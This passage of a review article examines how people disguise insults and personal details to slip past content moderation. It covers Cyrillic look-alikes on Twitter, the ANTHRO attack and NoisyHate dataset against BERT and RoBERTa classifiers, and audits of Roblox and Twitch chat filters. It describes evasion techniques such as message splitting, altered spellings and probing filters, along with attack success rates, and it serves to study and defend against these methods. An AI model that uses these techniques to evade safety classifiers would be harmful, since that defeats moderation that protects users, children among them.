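There is much less evidence from abuse. Cooper, Surdeanu and Blanco (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, took 41 offensive English words, replaced one letter at a time with a Cyrillic look-alike, and searched Twitter for the resulting spellings. They found 90,788 tweets from 31,878 accounts, posted between 2009 and December 2022. This shows that some people write offensive tweets this way, but not how common it is, because the search covered only altered words and missed tweets Twitter had already removed.

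Two annotators read 700 of the tweets. Almost all were offensive, but only 40% contained hate speech. The rest may not have broken any rule, in which case the users who posted them had little reason to evade a filter.

The spelling also casts some doubt on the motive. The tweets averaged nearly 17 non-Latin characters each, far more than needed to disguise one word. Some users probably ran the whole tweet through a tool that changes its lettering, which people also do for decoration. *Data interference* (2025) points out that look-alike characters are widespread on social media and that letter design is part of how brands and people present themselves.

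The classifiers failed, whatever the motive. Cooper and colleagues ran seven hate speech models on the 700 tweets as posted, then with the Cyrillic look-alikes replaced, and then with all the letters restored by hand.

| Version of the tweets | Range of F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| As posted | 0.04–0.52 | 32% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes replaced | 0.52–0.67 | 69% |
| All letters restored | 0.59–0.71 | 74% |

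Replacing the Cyrillic letters produced most of the improvement, but the researchers had searched for Cyrillic letters, so other collections might need a bigger table. The models were still inaccurate with the letters restored. One caught 98% of the hate speech, but fewer than half of the tweets it flagged were hateful.

The letters also confused Twitter's language detection, which labelled 62% of the collected tweets as Czech, a language that doesn't use Cyrillic. Annotators judged 92% of their sample to be in English. A platform that sends each post to a classifier for its language could send such a tweet to the wrong one. Spammers already cause similar errors on purpose. Cisco Talos found an English phishing email with hidden French words that misled Microsoft's language detection.

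### What normalisation repairs and what it damages

Normalisation is a series of separate repairs, and Unicode's standard forms cover only a few of them. One form, NFC, joins a letter and a separate accent mark into one character. Another, NFKD, splits such characters and also turns decorative letters into plain ones. Neither changes a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a".

| Disguise | Repair | Possible damage |
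|---|---|---|
| Decorative letters | NFKD | Formatting that carries meaning: "2³" becomes "23" |
| Accented letters | Remove the accents | Spanish "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus) |
| Letters from another alphabet | Table of look-alikes | Genuine Russian or Greek words become a mixture of alphabets |
| Invisible characters | Delete them | Persian spelling, and emoji made of several smaller ones |
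| Changed reading order | Store the letters in the order shown | Little; but simply deleting the controls can scramble text that mixes Arabic and English |
| Backspaces | Carry out the deletion | Probably none |

The damage would be small on an English-only forum and much greater on a worldwide platform. Persian writers, for example, need the zero-width non-joiner in many ordinary words. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that this invisible character keeps apart two letters that would otherwise join. In the año example, an insult filter may well flag the new word, which would be a false positive.

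A platform can limit the damage by applying the table of look-alikes only to words that mix alphabets. A Russian word is normally all Cyrillic, so this rule leaves it unchanged but still converts "idiot" spelled with one Cyrillic letter. However, the rule misses words made up entirely of look-alikes. In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) collected 2,433 altered spellings from 1,000 of the earlier tweets, and 172 of those spellings (7%) contained no original letter.

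The same paper measures how well ready-made tools restore the text. It compares their output with human-restored versions of the 700 tweets, on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The untouched tweets scored 0.53, compared with 0.52 after NFC and 0.53 after NFKD. Two tools that convert other alphabets to Latin letters reached 0.69. They convert mainly by sound, which causes errors when a letter looks like one Latin letter but sounds like another. The Cyrillic letter that looks like "p" is pronounced "r", so a disguised "stupid" can come out as "sturid".

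GPT-4o-mini reached 0.89 when given a few examples and asked to replace the odd characters. Hate speech models' F1 scores on the tweets it restored were at most 0.02 lower than on the tweets that people had restored. A language model also doesn't need a lookup table, which would have to be kept up to date because new look-alikes appeared in the tweets every year from 2009 to 2022. But running a language model on every message costs far more than using a table, and a platform that can afford it might as well ask the model whether the message breaks a rule.

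Boucher and colleagues propose another general defense: turning the text into an image and reading it back with character recognition software. On a translation system, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used look-alike characters. It also lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the character recognition software sometimes misread normal letters.

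Text disguised by an algorithm can be harder to repair than text disguised by real scammers. For *BitAbuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected scam emails reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud. About 8% of the English sentences contained disguised characters, mostly in place of vowels. For comparison, the researchers altered the remaining sentences with an algorithm called Viper. The table shows the share of words that each repair method restored correctly.

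| Method | Scammers' disguises | Viper's disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Table of look-alikes | 55% | 34% |
| Character recognition | 65% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 50% |
| Spell-checker | 89% | 71% |
| BERT model trained for the task | 99.8% | 95% |

All five did better on text scammers had written than on text altered by Viper. Viper replaces a fixed share of characters of any kind, while the scammers mostly replaced a few vowels. The trained model's near-perfect score may be somewhat inflated, since scam emails often reuse sentences and near copies could have been in both the training and test data. That wouldn't explain why the spell-checker, which needed no such training, also did better on the scammers' text.

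### How far spam and bait resemble abuse

Fixes for obfuscated spam should also work on obfuscated abuse. A Cyrillic letter disrupts tokenisation in the same way in "Bitcoin" as in "idiot", and the same character-mapping table corrects both. But estimates of how often spammers use each disguise don't apply to abuse, because spammers and abusive users have different goals and work under different conditions.

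A spammer who writes to huge numbers of strangers has good reason to build software, test it on private mailboxes and change tactics when the filter improves, while an angry fan gains little from doing so. Organised harassment campaigns and sellers of fake followers are more like spammers, so evidence from Gmail is more relevant to them.

Visible dots in a bank's name would expose a phishing email, so fraudsters have reason to use invisible characters and near-perfect look-alikes. A fan posting an insult can just type "id.iot". Engagement bait falls between these cases. "P.l.e.a.s.e l.i.k.e" looks odd, but the request is so small that readers may not care.

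Spam and bait usually have to make sense to people who have never met the sender, which rules out most code words. Hateful communities can use code words freely, so even a complete record of the disguises in Gmail would be little help in studying this kind of evasion.

Platforms also have more evidence to use when they look for spam. Bhalerao and colleagues note that most industrial classifiers probably combine the text with images, engagement figures and information about the user. Thousands of similar messages from new accounts are suspicious whatever their wording. When an ordinary account posts a single insult, the classifier has little besides the text, so a disguise that would fail in a spam campaign could succeed.

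## Misspellings collected from real comments: ANTHRO and NoisyHate

Spammers' habits are a poor guide to abuse, so researchers who want to know how people disguise insults have to look at insulting comments. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) did this by searching 18.3 million texts for altered spellings and collecting more than 600,000. Its attack, ANTHRO, uses only these spellings, whereas earlier character-level attacks follow rules that their designers invented.

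More than two thirds of the texts were hateful comments from online news. The rest included Reddit posts, Wikipedia comments, tweets and search queries. Le and colleagues chose these sources because offensive writing seemed likely to contain many altered spellings.

### How ANTHRO finds a respelled word

To help a program recognize "dirrrty" as a version of "dirty", Le and colleagues rely on the word's sound, which people usually keep when they respell it, as in "republikan".

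Le and colleagues start from Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Their version also treats look-alike symbols as letters, so "0" counts as "o" and "@" as "a". It can keep more than one letter at the start, because keeping only the first gives many unrelated words the same code.

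When the first two letters are fixed, "dirty" keeps "DI". The "r" becomes 6, the "t" becomes 3, the "y" drops out and a zero fills the last place, giving DI630. A run of the same consonant counts once, so "dirrrty" also gets DI630. The program computes a code for every distinct word in the 18.3 million texts and stores the words in a look-up table. For the two sentences "the demokRATs are dirrrty" and "the democrats arre not dirty", the table looks like this:

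| Code | Spellings stored under it |
|---|---|
| TH000 | the |
| DE5263 | democrats, demokRATs |
| AR000 | are, arre |
| DI630 | dirty, dirrrty |
| NO300 | not |

To find altered versions of "dirty", ANTHRO looks up the code DI630 and discards any word that is too many edits away. "Dirrrty" has two extra letters, so ANTHRO keeps it only if the limit is at least two edits. Le and colleagues used a limit of one in their attacks, which excludes "dirrrty", although they cite repeated letters as a reason why spell-checkers can't keep up with human spellings.

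Even the strict limit lets in some wrong words, because sound and edit distance only approximate meaning. "Dirt" shares the code DI630 with "dirty" and is one letter away from it, so ANTHRO would accept it as a respelling. Typos in Wikipedia's edit history are easier to interpret, because a later correction usually shows which word the writer meant. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) built its test data from such edits, but this method would be hard to apply to abusive comments, because few people go back to correct them.

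The collection also contains fewer than 600,000 ways to disguise an insult, because most of its words are inoffensive and "democrats" and "democRATs" count as different spellings.

### Do people write what the algorithms invent?

Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO with three earlier attacks. TextBugger (2018) imitates typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, which produces spellings like "sutpid" and "ignorajt". VIPER (2019), the algorithm that altered the scam emails in the BitAbuse study, replaces letters with accented versions in this comparison. DeepWordBug (2018), as Le and colleagues describe it, replaces letters with look-alike characters.

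The check against news comments searched 34 million comments for every variant that each attack could make of more than 3,000 offensive words. The check against Reddit used only five very common swear words, and counted a spelling only if at least 50 different people had used it.

| Attack | Found on Reddit | Share | Found in news comments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 266 of 323 | 82.4% | 16,000 of 29,000 | 55.7% |
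| TextBugger | 126 of 244 | 51.6% | 11,000 of 152,000 | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 1 of 31 | 3.2% | 25 of 19,000 | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0 of 31 | 0% | 51 of 19,000 | 0.27% |

ANTHRO had an advantage because its collection came largely from news comments and included about two million texts from Reddit. The 34 million news comments are probably the same ones Le and colleagues used to train a defence, and those did not overlap with ANTHRO's sources. But people who comment on similar sites probably share spelling habits. The results for the other three attacks are more informative because those attacks were not built from such comments.

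TextBugger looks much worse in news comments than on Reddit, partly because it generates so many spellings. About 11,000 of them appeared in the comments, compared with 16,000 of ANTHRO's, but some 141,000 others did not. A developer who tested a filter on a random sample of TextBugger's spellings would therefore be testing it mostly on spellings that none of the commenters used.

The near-zero shares for VIPER and DeepWordBug show only that these two algorithms choose unrealistic substitutions, not that look-alike characters are rare in abuse. Cooper and colleagues found more than 90,000 tweets with Cyrillic letters in offensive words. One letter can have many look-alikes, and an algorithm that picks one people don't use will produce a spelling that nobody has written. Habits may also differ between Twitter and news sites.

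All the shares in the table may be somewhat too high, because a match only shows that a string of characters occurs somewhere. TextBugger can turn "dumb" into "dub", and a comment about a dubbed film would count as evidence that people misspell "dumb" that way. ANTHRO's "dirt" has the same problem.

A match also doesn't show why someone wrote the word that way. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that most misspellings are accidents, though some people design them to get past moderation tools or spam filters. Others are meant as emphasis or jokes. A person who writes "diiirty" may be stretching the word for effect. Writing "democRATs" adds an insult to a word that no filter would block, so the altered text may break a rule that the original didn't.

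The writer's motive matters a great deal for estimating how many users try to evade moderation, but hardly at all for measuring recall, since a filter that misses "stuupid" misses it whether the writer was evasive or careless. Better evidence of evasion would be an altered spelling that became more common just after a site started blocking the ordinary one. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes an interactive database that could help find such evidence, since it lets users look up altered spellings, convert them back and monitor their use online.

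### Attacks on BERT and RoBERTa

The ANTHRO attack searches in much the same way as TextFooler, but it tries stored spellings instead of synonyms. Like TextFooler, it needs to see the classifier's scores.

Le and colleagues ran all four attacks on samples of 200 texts from each of three datasets, covering toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, and repeated the experiment three times. They counted only changes from "toxic" to "harmless". The targets were a version of BERT that ignores capitalization and RoBERTa, a related encoder that is case-sensitive.

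They also tested the attacks after passing the text through three normalisers: one that removes accents, one that replaces look-alike characters, and NeuSpell, a neural network that corrects misspellings. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three datasets.

| Attack | BERT | BERT with normalisers | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with normalisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
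| ANTHRO | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | over 99% | 11% |
| ANTHRO and TextBugger combined | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

VIPER almost always fooled RoBERTa but rarely fooled BERT, because this version of BERT first removes accents from its input. Removing accents from RoBERTa's input stopped VIPER there too. DeepWordBug failed against the table of look-alikes. These simple repairs therefore defeated only the two attacks whose spellings people hardly ever used.

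Le and colleagues argue that ANTHRO withstands spell-checking better than TextBugger because human spellings are more varied than the rules behind spell-checkers. Averaged over BERT and RoBERTa, adding NeuSpell to the other two normalisers cut ANTHRO's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and TextBugger's by 14.7. But the effect differed substantially between the attacks only on RoBERTa, where NeuSpell cut TextBugger's rate by 18 points and ANTHRO's by 3. On BERT, it cut both by about 12 points.

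Capital letters probably explain most of this difference. RoBERTa treats "democRATs" and "democrats" as different words, and ANTHRO was the only one of the four attacks to exploit that. Lower-casing messages before classification might remove much of ANTHRO's advantage. On the model that ignores capitals, TextBugger did more damage than ANTHRO's realistic spellings, both with and without normalisers.

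The paper's abstract gives success rates of around 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. These rates are for the combined attack, which could use either ANTHRO's or TextBugger's spelling for each word, and they include tests with the normalisers.

### Which spellings looked human

Le and colleagues took texts on which both ANTHRO and TextBugger had fooled BERT, and showed the two altered versions beside the original to two groups of people: crowdworkers and professional annotators experienced with toxic text. They asked which version better preserved the meaning and which was more likely to have been written by a person.

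The crowdworkers favoured ANTHRO in 82% of comparisons for meaning and 71% for resemblance to human writing, and the professionals did so in 75% and 70%. Each figure is based on only about 50 comparisons, but all four differ significantly from an even split. In the paper's abstract, ANTHRO beats TextBugger by 50% on meaning and 40% on resemblance to human writing. These are increases relative to the 50% expected from an even split.

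Participants thought "stuupid" looked like a real typo and "sutpid" didn't. They preferred "faiilure" to "faioure", and "ign0rant" to "ignorajt". Some judged a spelling by whether they had seen it on Reddit or YouTube, or by how many results it got in Reddit's search. That is a reasonable way to judge whether people use a spelling, but it isn't independent of the reality check, which also counted uses on Reddit.

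Readers in the comparison only had to pick the better of two options, so the result doesn't show that they failed to understand TextBugger's spellings. Most people can read "sutpid", and the survey of misspellings cites psychological research in which readers understood misspelt text with little effort, sometimes without noticing the errors. TextBugger's worst cases are errors that create another word, such as "garage" for "garbage".

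An angry fan doesn't care whether a message looks odd, so the relevant results for this attacker are those on meaning, which also favour ANTHRO.

### Training on real spellings

Le and colleagues tried two defences. Training BERT on texts with altered spellings taken from the 34 million news comments reduced ANTHRO's average success rate from 75% to 35%. The other defence was a small network that receives only the sound code of each word. ANTHRO succeeded against this network in 10% of attempts, because nearly all of ANTHRO's spellings keep the sound code of the original word.

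When the attack could also draw on TextBugger, it fooled the sound-based network 86% of the time on toxic comments and 92% on cyberbullying, compared with 72% and 67% for the retrained BERT. Replacing an "n" in "ignorant" with a "j" changes the word's phonetic code, so the network no longer recognises it. A defence designed around the way people usually respell words can therefore be weak against mechanical typos, which are rarer in real comments.

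Training on real disguised posts also helped in Cooper and colleagues' experiments with Cyrillic look-alikes. Four hate speech models had F1 scores between 0.24 and 0.52 on 700 offensive tweets with the look-alikes left in. After training on part of the collection, they scored between 0.70 and 0.88 on tweets held back for testing. The same training also raised scores on tweets with the Latin letters restored, from 0.57–0.71 to 0.91–0.94, so some of the gain must come from learning how the annotators defined hate speech.

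### Random spellings and chosen spellings

Le and colleagues' tests on Perspective show that an attack's effect depends heavily on how the attacker chooses spellings. They replaced randomly chosen words in 200 toxic comments with altered spellings from ANTHRO's collection. Perspective's figure fell from 0.95 for unaltered comments to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of each text and 0.82 when they altered half.

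When an algorithm searched for the most damaging spellings, the figure dropped to 0.12. Le and colleagues call these numbers precision, but a sample with no harmless comments can't produce false positives, so precision in the usual sense would have stayed at 1. The figures make sense only as recall. On that reading, Perspective missed about 14% of the comments it had previously caught when the spellings were random, and about 87% when the algorithm chose them.

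The two tests differ in their spellings and choice of words, as well as in whether they search. The random test used only spellings from real comments, whereas the search behind the 0.12 could also use TextBugger's. The random test was as likely to alter "the" as an insult, while the search began with the most influential words. The search also tried many spellings of each word and kept the best, which requires feedback from a classifier. Le and colleagues found that Perspective was vulnerable even when the search ran on a separate BERT classifier, so an attacker may not need Perspective's own scores.

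A typical user probably falls somewhere in between. The fan knows which word is the insult but types one spelling of it, without comparing scores. A rough estimate of how often this would have worked assumes that each comment depends on one insulting word. When half the words in a comment change at random, that word changes in only half of the comments, so Perspective's overall loss of about 14% of comments implies that an altered insult escaped it about 27% of the time. The same calculation gives about 21% for the test with a quarter of the words altered.

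A user who disguised only the insult would therefore have got past Perspective roughly one time in four. The estimate is too low if many of the comments contained several insults, because altering one would have left the others unchanged.

Repeated attempts would raise the user's chances considerably. If each new spelling had an independent one-in-four chance of success, 76% of users would succeed within five tries, since 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that recognises one misspelling of a common insult may well recognise another. Still, the number of tries a site allows could matter as much as the realism of the spellings. Testing only on random spellings will overstate how well a classifier resists a persistent user, while testing only against a search will make it look worse than it is for everyone else.

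### NoisyHate's 1,339 sentences

A fixed set of altered sentences avoids this problem of choosing spellings to suit each classifier, and it lets researchers compare classifiers directly. NoisyHate is one such set, and two of ANTHRO's five creators helped build it. Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from Jigsaw's public data and replaced words with altered spellings that people had posted online. They had recruited workers rate the quality of the results and dropped those with low ratings, which left 1,339 sentences. Each comes with its original version.

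At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's accuracy was 81.4% on the original sentences and 67.2% on the altered ones. A BERT classifier's accuracy was 55.7% on the altered sentences. All 1,339 sentences are toxic, so accuracy is the same as recall.

Perspective caught about 1,090 of the original sentences and 900 of the altered ones, so it must have missed at least 190 that it had caught before. That is an attack success rate of at least 17%, close to the 14% from the random test on Perspective, though the two studies used different comments and altered different shares of the words. Both figures are far below the 87% from the search.

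Perspective's 67.2% comes from 1,339 sentences, so its margin of error is only about 2.5 percentage points. This makes it much stronger evidence than the same paper's retest of four old attack sentences. Ye and colleagues' choice of sentences is a bigger source of uncertainty than the sample size.

A sample sentence on NoisyHate's download page, *Noisy_Hate_Data*, was originally "this is pretty much exactly how i feel damn", and the altered version ends in "daaammnn". The sentence has a toxicity rating of 0.7, carried over from Jigsaw's data, but an insult rating of only 0.2. It isn't aimed at anybody, and the stretched word reads as emphasis. Many sites would permit both versions. On those sites, a classifier would be right to let the altered sentence through, but it would count as a miss on NoisyHate.

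The spellings are real, but they were inserted into comments written by other people. Someone who disguises one word may also shorten the sentence, disguise other words or rely on what the audience already knows, and insertion loses all of this. Cooper and colleagues' work with look-alike letters suggests how much difference insertion can make. They took disguised words from 1,000 real tweets, inserted them into nearly 30,000 other tweets and asked GPT-4o-mini to restore the text. The restored versions scored 0.96 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.89 for real disguised tweets.

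The real tweets were more heavily disguised, scoring 0.53 before any repair compared with 0.64 for the tweets with inserted words. Inserted spellings may therefore make a test too easy, at least for look-alike letters. Nobody has made the same comparison for NoisyHate's misspellings.

NoisyHate's lack of harmless sentences is a more serious limitation, because a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. Training on disguised insults can push a classifier toward flagging everything, as it did with Detoxify, and on NoisyHate that training would have looked like an improvement.

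### What newer models might do

The scores date from 2023 at the latest, and Perspective has changed since then. Ye and colleagues published NoisyHate as a conference paper in June 2025, under a longer title that presents it as a realistic benchmark for moderation models. They say the dataset's spellings differ in character from those in earlier sets made by algorithms, and suggest using it to test how well models correct and interpret altered spellings.

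There seems to be no published test of a 2025 or 2026 model on NoisyHate or ANTHRO's collection. Cooper and colleagues (2025) suggest trying their repair method on ANTHRO in future. Large models can probably read most of these spellings, given how well GPT-4o-mini restored look-alike letters. The small classifiers that many platforms run first may not read them as well. The study of Wikipedia typos tested models with 200 million to 13 billion parameters in six languages, and typos hurt the performance of all of them. Size wasn't the only factor, since the mT5 models did best, probably because of the amount of text in their training data. The study didn't test moderation.

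The closest test of current models on disguised text is in Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) gives altered characters to 12 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compares their moderation decisions on matched texts. It also separates three kinds of failure: misreading the characters, failing to recover the intended wording, and misjudging the text. NoisyHate's accuracy figures don't separate these. A model that lets the "daaammnn" sentence through might have failed to recognise the word, or it might have recognised it and judged it acceptable.

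## Live chat filters on Roblox and Twitch

Collections such as ANTHRO's show which spellings people use, but not whether a filter had just blocked the writer or how many other spellings the writer had tried. In a live chat, a writer can be blocked and try other spellings within seconds. A Roblox player sees hash marks in place of a word and can type something else straight away.

Two teams have audited live chat filters from the outside. One recorded what players wrote on Roblox, and the other sent prepared messages through the filter on Twitch, a live video site with a chat beside each stream.

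### Two million messages read from a screen

Roblox offers no way for outsiders to collect its chat data, so Kaushik and colleagues recorded the chat window on video for *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026). They joined public servers of four popular games at various times in 2024 and 2025, using the versions for ages 9 and up and 13 and up, and watched without taking part. A program reconnected every hour to sample different servers. Character recognition software then turned 336 hours of video into 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users.

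The software recovered 92% of the 10,731 messages the team had typed out by hand, with a text similarity of 97%. That is good enough for reading conversations but less suited to studying spelling, because a transcription error can pass for a deliberate respelling. For example, one transcript has "mv name" where the player presumably typed "my name".

The team also removed lines that were more than 85% alike, because the same message appears in many video frames. By the similarity formula used elsewhere in the study, "what's your name" and "what's your n@me" are 94% alike, so this step may have deleted some of the retries they were looking for. They also couldn't detect invisible characters or Cyrillic look-alikes from a recording, because these appear normal on screen.

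The chat window shows messages after filtering. Hash marks covered all or part of 88,273 lines, about 4.3%. (The per-game figures give 4.6% overall, apparently because they leave out about 100,000 messages the team labelled by hand.) The share ranged from 3.0% in Adopt Me! to 6.3% in Berry Avenue. These shares are far above the 0.01% detection rate Roblox gave for 2024, but that rate covers all uploads and may not count every masked word.

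Nobody outside Roblox can see the text behind the hash marks. The 4.3% therefore includes real violations and false positives in unknown proportions, and the filter's recall can't be calculated from the recordings.

### What got through

To find violations that the filter had missed, Kaushik and colleagues divided the chat into 38,856 blocks of 50 lines, because a message like "what address" means little on its own. Two annotators labelled 2,000 random blocks. They judged 287 of the 1,967 English blocks unsafe, or 14.6%. If each unsafe block held just one unsafe message, about one message in 340 would be unsafe.

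The researchers used the labelled blocks to test four language models that they could run on their own computers, which kept children's messages away from other companies. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, flagged 71.4% of the unsafe blocks (the paper's discussion gives 72.4%), but about two thirds of the blocks it flagged were safe.

The model's recall in the actual search was probably lower than 71.4%. To get that figure, the researchers counted a block as flagged unless the model called it "Absolutely SAFE", but in the search they considered only the 5,208 blocks it called "Absolutely UNSAFE". They had also improved the model's instructions by studying its mistakes on the same labelled blocks they used to measure recall.

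The researchers then read samples from each category of violation until they found no new patterns, and agreed with 322 of the model's 440 verdicts, or 73%. If that share held for all 5,208 flagged blocks, about 3,800 would be unsafe, or roughly one in ten of all blocks. The random sample suggests one in seven, so the model seems to have missed many unsafe blocks.

The model's instructions defined "unsafe" broadly. They listed "damn" and talk about being gay or lesbian as clearly unsafe, so some of these blocks may not have broken any Roblox rule.

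Kaushik and colleagues conclude that grooming, in which someone builds a child's trust in order to exploit them, was the dominant kind of harm, but that ranking depends on how many blocks they chose to read in each category. They confirmed 54 of the 80 blocks they read that the model had labeled as grooming, and 51 of the 60 it had labeled as bullying and harassment. If those rates hold for all the blocks the model put in each category, there were about 850 blocks of grooming and 1,150 of bullying and harassment. Even 850 blocks of grooming in 336 hours of video is a lot for a platform used by so many children.

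In many of these conversations, players didn't change their wording to evade the filter, so even a perfect spelling corrector wouldn't have helped. They asked each other's age, where they lived and what other apps they used, mostly in ordinary words. The filter usually masked common swear words and sometimes a whole phrase, but it often missed harm that built up over several harmless-looking messages.

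### Players who tried again

To study evasion, Kaushik and colleagues selected users with at least seven masked messages, sampling across games and across users with high, medium and low shares of masked messages. They read chat histories until further users added no new techniques, which took 12,612 messages from 94 users. They describe six techniques.

| Technique | What the player does | Example |
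|---|---|---|
| Message splitting | Spreads a blocked word or sentence over several lines | "numbe", then "r" |
| Rewording | Says the same thing in a different form | "My name is also …" becomes "… is my name too" |
| Altered spelling | Spells a word by sound, or adds or drops characters | A swear word without its last letter |
| Code word | Uses an abbreviation or substitute | "f4" for a swear word |
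| Letter-for-symbol swap | Replaces letters with similar-looking symbols or digits | "n@me" |
| Probing | Tries one variant after another to see what passes | An app's initials, then a description of its name |

Message splitting was the most frequent technique in the reviewed sample, though the paper gives no counts. Players often split their messages in response to a block. One player who was asking for a phone number typed "numbe" and "r" just after the filter masked a message.

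Splitting a word across messages is particularly hard for a live filter to stop, even one that reads several lines together. The filter has to allow or block "numbe" before the user sends the "r", and by then everyone has seen the first line. Masking the "r" would help little, since readers can guess the word. The filter also can't treat short fragments as suspicious, because many players routinely chat that way.

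Probing a filter resembles the search an attack algorithm runs, but the user makes a handful of attempts instead of hundreds and sees no scores. In one case, a player asked whether others had a certain app and saw its name masked. The player tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking, and then described how the name began and ended. The complaint shows that the player knew about the filter and was trying to get around it. Altered spellings collected from comments rarely come with such clear evidence of motive.

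Other examples may not be attempts to evade the filter. The paper lists "CHAT5" as a letter-for-symbol swap, but a filter would have no reason to block "chats". The word before it contains a stray "2", so the "5" may be a typing or transcription error. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that many players are children who are still learning to spell.

The categories also overlap. The paper uses one exchange as an example of both message splitting and code words, and the player who described the app's name spread the description over several lines. Any count of the techniques would depend on how the researchers sorted such cases.

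The players' methods are closest to the character-level attacks among those that researchers have automated. Rewording is a short paraphrase written by hand. Synonym substitution, the most common attack in the research literature, isn't among the six techniques. The code words in the sample were all swearing or insults, although people elsewhere use code words for many other subjects.

### A few users with many masked messages

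Kaushik and colleagues show in a chart, without giving a percentage, that a small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages. Some concentration is expected because some people write much more than others. The average user in the recordings wrote 19 messages and had fewer than one masked. At the average rate, someone who wrote 200 would have about nine masked, even if their messages were no worse than other players'.

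But talkativeness can't be the whole explanation. For the eight users considered for review whose figures the paper reports, the filter had masked between 43% and 100% of each user's messages, at least ten times the average.

Kaushik and colleagues infer that Roblox mostly judges each message without considering the sender's record. They recommend using a slower, better model for users whose messages the filter has repeatedly blocked, which would take far less compute than using it for everyone. The recommendation makes sense, but the recordings are weak evidence for the inference because they can't show whether Roblox suspended a user the next day.

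Roblox has at least one system that tracks users over time. According to ROOST, a group that shares open safety tools, Roblox's Sentinel adds up weak warning signs across a user's recent messages and alerts investigators. Roblox (2025) says trained analysts review these cases, and their decisions help update the system as people find new ways to avoid detection. Sentinel looks for signs of child endangerment, so it wouldn't stop someone who keeps finding new ways to swear.

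### What the recordings can't show

The audit doesn't establish how common each technique is on Roblox. The researchers chose users whom the filter had blocked many times, so they left out anyone who evaded it without ever having a message masked. Reading until no new techniques appear is a good way to find which ones exist, but it doesn't measure their frequency and can miss rare ones.

The recordings are also a poor basis for calculating how often attempts fail. A failed attempt appears as hash marks, which could hide a fourth spelling of the same word or an unrelated sentence. Successful attempts are readable, so a collection of examples will make evasion look easier than it is.

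The team recorded only public servers. On private servers, which individual players control, people may know one another better and share more code words, or they may have less reason to break the rules. The annotators also worked only on English chat, where Roblox's tools are probably strongest. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports that Roblox has disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates.

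Roblox has changed since the recordings. It told Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that it began requiring facial age checks for chat in January 2026. Roblox also upgraded its filter that March.

### Roblox's work on the same techniques

Kaushik and colleagues wrote that they were reporting their findings to Roblox. Help Net Security covered the audit in May 2026 in *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words*, which includes no comment from the company. But Roblox has published its own work on several of the techniques.

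Roblox was using its classifier for personal information by late 2024. It asked moderators to invent ways of requesting and sharing personal details, then had language models produce variations, such as "THE PAAS WURD IS" for "the password is". Roblox added the examples the classifier missed to the training data. It also generated artificial chats, because real users tend to use the same popular phrases and a model trained only on their chats could miss rarer ones.

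In its March 2026 announcement, Roblox said early tests showed much better detection of letter-for-symbol swaps and "more sophisticated attempts to bypass filters". It said the upgrade cut missed cases of sharing or requesting personal information by a factor of 20. The announcement gives no rates before or after, so it is unclear how many still get through.

Roblox also tested warnings and time-outs, which reduced filtered messages by 5%. Filtered messages would also fall if users got better at evading the filter, but penalties following abuse reports fell by 6%, which suggests that behaviour improved slightly.

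The second version of the classifier is the most direct defense against message splitting. According to Roblox's documentation for the model, it reads the message together with the surrounding chat and tracks who wrote each line. This should help when a player spreads a phone number over several lines, or when two players piece one together. When the input exceeds 512 tokens, the classifier drops the oldest lines first, so fragments sent far enough apart would no longer appear together.

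On Roblox's updated internal test set, the new version has an F1 of 90.5%, compared with 63.4% for the old one. The old version had scored 94% on the company's 2025 test set. Part of the drop occurred because Roblox gave the old version only one speaker's lines in the new comparison. The updated set probably also contains harder evasions.

Roblox has released a public benchmark too. Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models* says it consists of artificial group chats with phonetic respellings, character swaps, coded language and information split across messages, along with harmless chats that resemble them. The new classifier scores about 89% on it, compared with 65% for the old one. Roblox trained the new version partly on its own artificial chats, which may give it an advantage over other companies' models. The published scores also combine all the techniques, so they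 don't show how well the classifier handles information split across messages.

### Sending messages to an empty channel on Twitch

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitch's AutoMod, which is a different system from Discord's tool of the same name. The researchers wrote or chose every test message themselves, which avoided the problem of hidden text. AutoMod uses machine learning to detect suspicious messages and holds them until a streamer or moderator allows or rejects them. Streamers choose which kinds of content it looks for and how strictly.

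The team created channels that nobody else watched, so no outsider saw the hateful messages. One bot posted them, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third received AutoMod's notices about the messages it held. Some messages reached neither of the receiving bots. Most of these contained particular slurs, so Twitch had presumably blocked them before they reached AutoMod, and the researchers counted them as caught. Twitch also kept banning the bots, so the team needed at least 30 accounts to finish.

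Between December 2024 and January 2025, researchers tested Twitch's AutoMod on over 107,000 comments from four datasets, setting its filters for disability, sexuality and gender, misogyny, and race and religion to their strictest level.

| Dataset | Contents | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Real social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Texts people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers | 41% | 41% |
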